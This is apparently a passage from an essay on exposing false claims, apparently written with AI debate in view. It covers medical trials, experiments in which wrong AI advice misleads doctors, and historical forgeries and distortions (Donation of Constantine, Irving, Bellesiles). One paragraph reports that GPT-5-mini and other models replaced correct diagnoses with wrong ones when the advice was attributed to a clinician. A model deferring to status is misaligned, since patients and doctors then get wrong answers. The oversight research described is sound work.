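Randomisation stops an advocate from choosing whom to compare. With thousands of patients, random assignment makes the treatment and comparison groups nearly alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Observational studies of women after the menopause found less heart disease among those who took hormones, and by the 1990s hormones were among the most commonly prescribed medicines. But the women who chose to take them also tended to be richer and healthier. When the Women's Health Initiative assigned hormones or a placebo at random, the apparent protection against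 heart disease disappeared.

Trial registration limits researchers' freedom to choose which results to present. Before a trial starts, they record in a public registry what they will test, on how many patients, and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Suppose a drug has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the researchers have to name one outcome in advance, the chance of a false success falls to 5%. A registry also lets critics see how many trials began and ask what happened to the unpublished ones, which makes it harder to build a case from only the favourable trials.

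These rules work only if someone compares the published paper with the registry, and they do not prevent researchers from measuring the wrong outcome. If CAST had measured extra heartbeats instead of deaths, the drugs would have appeared successful.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial can show which treatment is best for a disease, but a doctor still has to work out which disease the patient has. Several experiments have tested what happens when an AI system gives the doctor a wrong answer.

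In an early experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also showed which parts of the chest X-ray it had used. Models that were deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

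According to HealthDay (2023), clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they saw the explanations, and the small improvement over seeing no explanations could have been chance. The explanations should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Language models explain their advice in words, which may be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray or may only be more convincing. Two studies published in 2026 give enough detail to assess the effects of language models' right and wrong advice separately.

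In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation, but whether the doctor could see its suggestions was randomised. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered exam questions about skin disease. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and could change their own. This study was not randomised, so some doctors might have changed their answers on a second look even without the model's help.

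The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the published counts. For the family doctors, it uses only the first diagnosis they listed.

| Doctors | Model's answer | Without seeing it | After seeing it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | Right | 64% | 82% | +18 |
| Family doctors | Wrong | 30% | 12% | −18 |
| Skin doctors | Right | 73% | 90% | +16 |
| Skin doctors | Wrong | 52% | 34% | −18 |

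Wrong advice swayed doctors about as much as right advice did. Overall accuracy still rose in both studies because the models were right more often than wrong. Without help, doctors were less accurate on the questions the models got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. Bad advice was therefore more common on questions where doctors were less able to recognise it.

The skin doctors corrected 64% of their wrong answers when the model was right and abandoned 35% of their right answers when it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. By this measure, true advice was more persuasive than false advice, as it was with the single advocates in the COVID-19 debate experiment.

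The figures for the family doctors are less certain, because only 98 consultations involved wrong advice and one author worked for the company that makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues also found that doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 57% of cases when they could see that diagnosis and 40% when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .09). As the 40% shows, doctors and AI models often make the same mistake independently, so without a comparison group every shared mistake would look like persuasion.

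Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, accuracy on the affected ones was about 62%, nearly 29 points lower than with the unaltered advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none.

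### What makes wrong advice convincing

The form of the advice seems to affect how often doctors repeat its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4 or to none. When GPT-4's preferred diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only that diagnosis, with little or no explanation, gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time, and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did so 63% to 80% of the time.

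Surprisingly, a list of alternatives made doctors more likely to accept the wrong favourite. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete list, so doctors stop thinking of others. A list from one adviser is also a poor substitute for an opponent, because nobody argues that the favourite is wrong. But GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list and on only four when it reasoned step by step. Its mistakes were not the same in every format, so the comparison partly reflects which cases it got wrong in each.

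Citations were even more strongly associated with the skin doctors' choices. When the model was wrong, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported the model, and in two of the 25 where they thought none did. The passages were real, but a text about the right disease may not establish the answer to a particular question. Unlike the judges in the debates about hidden stories, the skin doctors had no opposing debater to quote the context, and the study hid the titles of the sources. The numbers are small, and the cause may run the other way, since doctors who already found the model's answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it in the passages.

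Experts seem harder to mislead than the public, although it is unclear by how much. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. An AI model gave a diagnosis, and a language model explained it to some participants. With these explanations, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the diagnosis was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice that was right less than about 61% of the time would have made people less accurate overall.

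Wrong verdicts hardly affected 153 primary care doctors in a second experiment. But these doctors had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they are not comparable with the changes in the table.

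A source's status can also persuade without any argument. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave wrong advice to seven AI models that had already made a diagnosis. The advice was worded the same whether it came from a clinician or a layperson, but every model was less accurate after a clinician's advice than after a layperson's. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after a clinician's advice and 15 after a layperson's. Although it could have declined to answer, it adopted the diagnosis in the advice in most of the 116 cases.

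### Missing opponents and unconfirmed diagnoses

None of these experiments gave the doctor two equally able advisers who argued for different diagnoses, so they measure how well a doctor resists one adviser, as in a consultancy, and not whether an opponent would expose the error. In the skin questions, for example, an opponent could have pointed to the sentence in a guideline that separates two similar conditions. Most of the wrong advice was also a model's own mistake, and researchers inserted the other errors as part of a test. An advocate who looked for the most convincing false diagnosis might mislead doctors more often.

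All of them also used cases with a known answer, so they left out patients whose diagnosis is never confirmed by a test, operation or later illness. A false diagnosis is least likely to be exposed in these patients. A diagnosis can go unconfirmed because the doctor treats several possible diseases at once, or because the patient recovers, moves away or dies without an autopsy.

Researchers who study real clinics usually have to rely on expert opinion instead. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which a panel reviewed 1,000 cases where a language model had warned clinicians that something they had recorded looked wrong or harmful. The panel rated 92% of the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and rejected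 it in 23%. In these clinics, ignoring good advice may have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. But experts who review a case afterwards usually depend on what the clinician wrote down. If the record leaves out an important symptom, the panel and the model can both be wrong, and their agreement will look like evidence that the advice was right.

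## History: case studies of false accounts

Historians cannot rerun the past, so they work from whatever documents and objects happen to survive. Now and then someone finds a new source, but a historian who doubts an account cannot get one on demand, whereas a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can often order another test.

Historians expose different kinds of false claims in different ways. A claim about a particular fact, such as the date of a letter, fails if the letter mentions a later event. A causal claim is harder to refute, because historians cannot remove the supposed cause and see what changes. They can show that it came too late, or that the effect occurred in places where it was missing. An overall interpretation, such as the view that early Americans had little interest in guns, rests on many facts. Critics usually attack it by showing that some of those facts are wrong or that the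 author left others out.

### The Donation of Constantine

For centuries, popes supported their claims to political power with a document called the Donation of Constantine. In it, the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western empire in gratitude for curing his leprosy. Constantine ruled in the early fourth century, but a forger wrote the document, probably in the eighth.

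Medieval church lawyers copied the Donation of Constantine into their standard collections alongside genuine texts. Even opponents of papal power often accepted it. Dante, for example, argued only that Constantine had no right to give the empire away. A few people objected. Emperor Otto III called the document a forgery in 1001, and in 1433 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa noted that early histories did not mention the gift.

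In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the document's language was wrong for its supposed date. The forger called Roman officials "satraps", a title for Persian governors that Romans of Constantine's time did not use for their own. He also ranked Constantinople among the leading Christian cities before Constantine had founded it. Valla added that emperors kept ruling Italy afterwards, and asked why nobody had any coins from a pope's reign over the empire.

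Most of this evidence had been available all along. Earlier readers mainly lacked Valla's ability to recognise how Latin had changed. The forgery had lasted about 700 years, and roughly another 150 passed before Cesare Baronius, the leading Catholic historian of his day, accepted that it was a forgery.

### Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, claimed that Hitler neither knew of nor approved the extermination of the Jews. He had found unpublished documents and interviewed members of Hitler's staff, and his books had come out with leading publishers. Most historians rejected his conclusion, but the historian Richard Evans writes in *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial* that they widely assumed his scholarship met normal standards.

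The American historian Deborah Lipstadt accused Irving of distorting evidence, and in 1996 he sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. English law required them to prove the accusation, so they hired Evans to examine Irving's work. From January 1998 to April 1999, Evans and two doctoral students traced its claims back to the original German documents.

One of these was a note by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about a telephone call on 30 November 1941. Irving presented its words "no liquidation" as proof that Hitler had forbidden all killing of Jews. But the note concerned a single transport of Jews from Berlin, and there was no evidence that Hitler gave the order. Irving also misread *haben* (have) as *Juden* (Jews) in Himmler's log for the next day, which turned the entry into an order for Jews to stay where they were.

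In his account of Kristallnacht, the Nazi attacks on Jews across Germany in November 1938, Irving described a message sent during the night as Hitler's order to stop the violence. The message forbade only arson against Jewish shops and similar property, and let other destruction continue. Irving's account took eleven pages, and Evans needed more than seventy to compare it with the sources.

In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, the judge, Charles Gray (2000), considered nineteen allegations that Irving had distorted evidence and upheld nearly all of them. He rejected the complaint that Irving had suppressed a widow's account of Hitler's reaction to a mass shooting, because Irving might not have known of the account and could reasonably have discounted such third-hand evidence. Gray ruled only on how Irving had treated the evidence, not on what had happened in Nazi Germany.

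Gray also had to decide whether Irving's distortions were deliberate. The vast majority favoured Hitler, and Gray had seen none that harmed him. This pattern is weaker evidence of intent than a simple calculation would suggest. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm Hitler, ten in a row would all help him about once in a thousand times. But the defence chose the examples, and a historian with strong opinions can make sincere mistakes that all support those opinions. Gray also considered Irving's explanations, speeches and political associates before finding that Irving had acted deliberately.

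Irving had also relied on a forgery. In 1964 he obtained a copy of a supposed German order from 1945, which suggested that the Allied bombing of Dresden might have killed 250,000 people. The city's archivist had warned him that it was forged, but he printed it without reservation in a 1966 edition of his book on the raid. The figure in the genuine order was 25,000. Irving reported the lower toll in a letter to *The Times*, yet in the 1990s he was still claiming 100,000 deaths or more.

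The judgment came in April 2000, 23 years after Irving published *Hitler's War*. The historians Martin Broszat and Charles Sydnor had examined parts of his work earlier, but Evans's report was the first full-length investigation.

### Arming America

Michael Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued that few Americans owned guns before the mid-nineteenth century. His best-known evidence came from probate inventories, which list a dead person's possessions. He said he had read more than 11,000 of them, and that only 14.7% of those from 1765 to 1790 included a gun. His 1996 article on the subject won a prize for the best article in its journal that year. His book *Arming America* followed in 2000, with over 120 pages of notes.

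Prominent historians praised the book, and a reviewer for Christianity Today (2002) named it one of the ten best he read that year. Most early critics supported gun rights, which made them easy to dismiss as partisans. One was Clayton Cramer, a software engineer with a master's degree in history, who had campaigned against gun control. In *What Clayton Cramer Saw and (Nearly) Everyone Else Missed*, Cramer recalls checking citations for twelve hours before finding one that was completely correct. *Fall from Grace* (Lindgren, 2002), a review by a law professor who counted the probate records again with a colleague, gives other examples of errors.

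| Claim in *Arming America* | What critics found |
|---|---|
| In 1630, Massachusetts Bay had 100 guns for about 1,000 people | A plan from early 1629 to ship arms for 100 men from England |
| A 1792 law said that militiamen should "be constantly provided with" a musket | The law told each man to "provide himself" with one |
| All 186 Providence inventories belonged to men | 17 belonged to women |
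| Only two of the 186 wills in the Providence files mentioned a gun | About 100 of these people had left no will |
| The San Francisco court held the probate records he had counted | The court said that the 1906 earthquake and fire had destroyed them |

In the first example, the wrong date helped to hide the wrong description. Cramer (2001) points out in *Why Footnotes Matter* that the correct date would have led historians to ask how anyone could count the guns in a colony that did not yet exist.

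One check of Bellesiles's figures required no archival research. For 1765 to 1790, he reported guns in 14.2% of 1,200 frontier inventories, 18.3% of southern ones and 14.7% overall. Only the frontier was below the overall average. Its rate was half a point below and the southern rate was 3.6 points above, so about 170 southern inventories would have been enough to balance all 1,200 from the frontier. Lindgren put the limit at about 200. Yet Bellesiles listed sixteen southern counties, and a single large one would have produced more than 200 inventories within a few years. The journal that published his 1996 article had not asked him for sample sizes, which would have made the problem fairly obvious.

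Bellesiles also linked guns to violence, arguing that early America had little of either. According to Lindgren, homicide rates then were at least as high as modern ones, and Bellesiles had missed every homicide prosecution in 46 years of records from Plymouth Colony. These corrections remove his evidence for a causal link, but they do not show that guns have no effect on violence.

By January 2001, critics had described the impossible averages and missing records in online discussions among scholars. That April, Columbia University still awarded the book the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history. Academic journals began publishing detailed critiques about a year after the book came out. Bellesiles resigned in 2002 after a committee of outside historians issued a critical report, and Columbia withdrew the prize that December, six years after the original article, as Emory Magazine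 reported.

The committee's findings were less sweeping than some critics'. Katz, Gray and Ulrich (2002), in *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles*, found falsification in his main table of probate figures. Bellesiles had labelled a column "1765–1790", but he told the committee he had left out another scholar's inventories from around 1774 because they listed too many guns. For the Vermont and Providence records, the committee found serious carelessness but could not establish intent. Bellesiles said a flood had destroyed most of his notes. According to The Week's *The historical profession's greatest modern scandal, two decades later*, he still stands by the book.

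The committee also found a mistake by one of the critics, Lindgren. Bellesiles had written that 57% of Connecticut's troops in 1746 had no guns, but about 81% of the men in the surviving returns were armed. Lindgren suggested that Bellesiles had taken a company in which 57% were armed and reversed the figure. The original letter shows that 57 men in that company lacked guns, so Bellesiles had the right number but applied it to the whole force.

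### The cost of checking

Irving's and Bellesiles's arguments held up until someone compared their citations with the sources, which took far longer than reading the books. Cramer spent thousands of hours on *Arming America*. Even the committee, which had a research assistant and only had to examine probate and militia records, could not check every source in question. The defence in the Irving case cost about £2 million, according to The Independent's *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving*, although that covered the whole case, not just the research.

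Historians rarely do this work for one another. Evans explains that it is slow, most of them have better things to do, and they expect colleagues to report documents honestly. The historian Eric Foner said the Bancroft judges also "operate on a basis of trust".

People with a motive to discredit these accounts did much of the checking. Valla worked for a king who was fighting the pope over Naples, Penguin and Lipstadt had a lawsuit to defend, and Cramer opposed gun control. This supports the idea of giving every advocate an opponent. But an opponent's motives also give others a reason not to listen. When Cramer reported the altered militia law to email lists for historians, the moderators of at least two let Bellesiles deny the error and then closed the discussion. Cramer began posting scans of the cited pages. Like the verified quotations in debate experiments, the scans let readers check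 a claim without trusting the person making it.

Spot checks would take much less work. Cramer proposes that history journals check a random 5% or 10% of the citations in each paper they accept. If a fifth of an author's citations are wrong, checking 20 of them will turn up at least one error 99% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 33%, and the most important error may be in a citation that nobody checks. Cramer also recognises that spot checks would not catch selective use of evidence.

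Language models could make such checks even less work where the sources are online. They would be less help with unscanned papers in a distant archive, and they would need to notice relevant documents that an author had not cited. The history questions that Tan and colleagues put to AI models came from exams, so they tested neither skill.

These case studies cannot show how often false accounts succeed, because they include only falsehoods that someone exposed, and an unexamined false account looks just like a sound one. Surveys of randomly chosen citations, which researchers have done mainly in medicine, can show how often citations are wrong, but not how often conclusions are.

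### Can an interpretation be false?

Some theorists doubt that an overall interpretation can be false. From the 1970s, the American historian Hayden White argued that the same events can be told as a tragedy, a romance or a comedy, and that the evidence does not determine which one a historian should write. On this view, individual statements can be false, but the story that connects them is partly a literary choice.

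Evans accepts that the evidence seldom proves one interpretation right and all others wrong, but he thinks it can rule some out. Historians date the Nazi leadership's decision to murder all the Jews of Europe anywhere from early 1941 to the spring of 1942. The surviving documents allow for that disagreement, but they rule out a date in 1933 and the claim that the murders never happened.

The example is persuasive, but it concerns a date, and an interpretation built on a vague term is harder to rule out. Bellesiles argued that America had no "gun culture" before the Civil War, but never clearly defined the term. Lindgren compares this to asking whether America has a horse culture. People in the eighteenth century depended on horses far more than people do now, but had no riding magazines or cowboy films. Bellesiles was wrong if a gun culture means growing up with guns and using them as tools,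 but right if it means magazines and films about guns.

An advocate can therefore keep defending an interpretation after many of the facts offered for it have been discredited. Some defenders of *Arming America* said that the errors affected only the probate figures, although critics had found others in its accounts of militias, homicide and travel. In *Bellesiles's Arming America Redux*, Cramer complains that Pamela Haag's later book, *The Gunning of America*, makes many of the same arguments. That alone does not make Haag wrong, since an earlier author may have defended a true conclusion badly.

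Evans also writes that reasonable historians can easily tell an imaginative reading of the sources from a manipulation of them. That may be true once someone has compared the text with its sources, but the prizes for Bellesiles's work suggest that it is not easy before then. Even after such a comparison, informed people can disagree about a historian's work as a whole. Evans concluded that Irving did not deserve to be called a historian, while Gray, who accepted nearly all of Evans's specific criticisms, thought Irving's military history had much to commend it.
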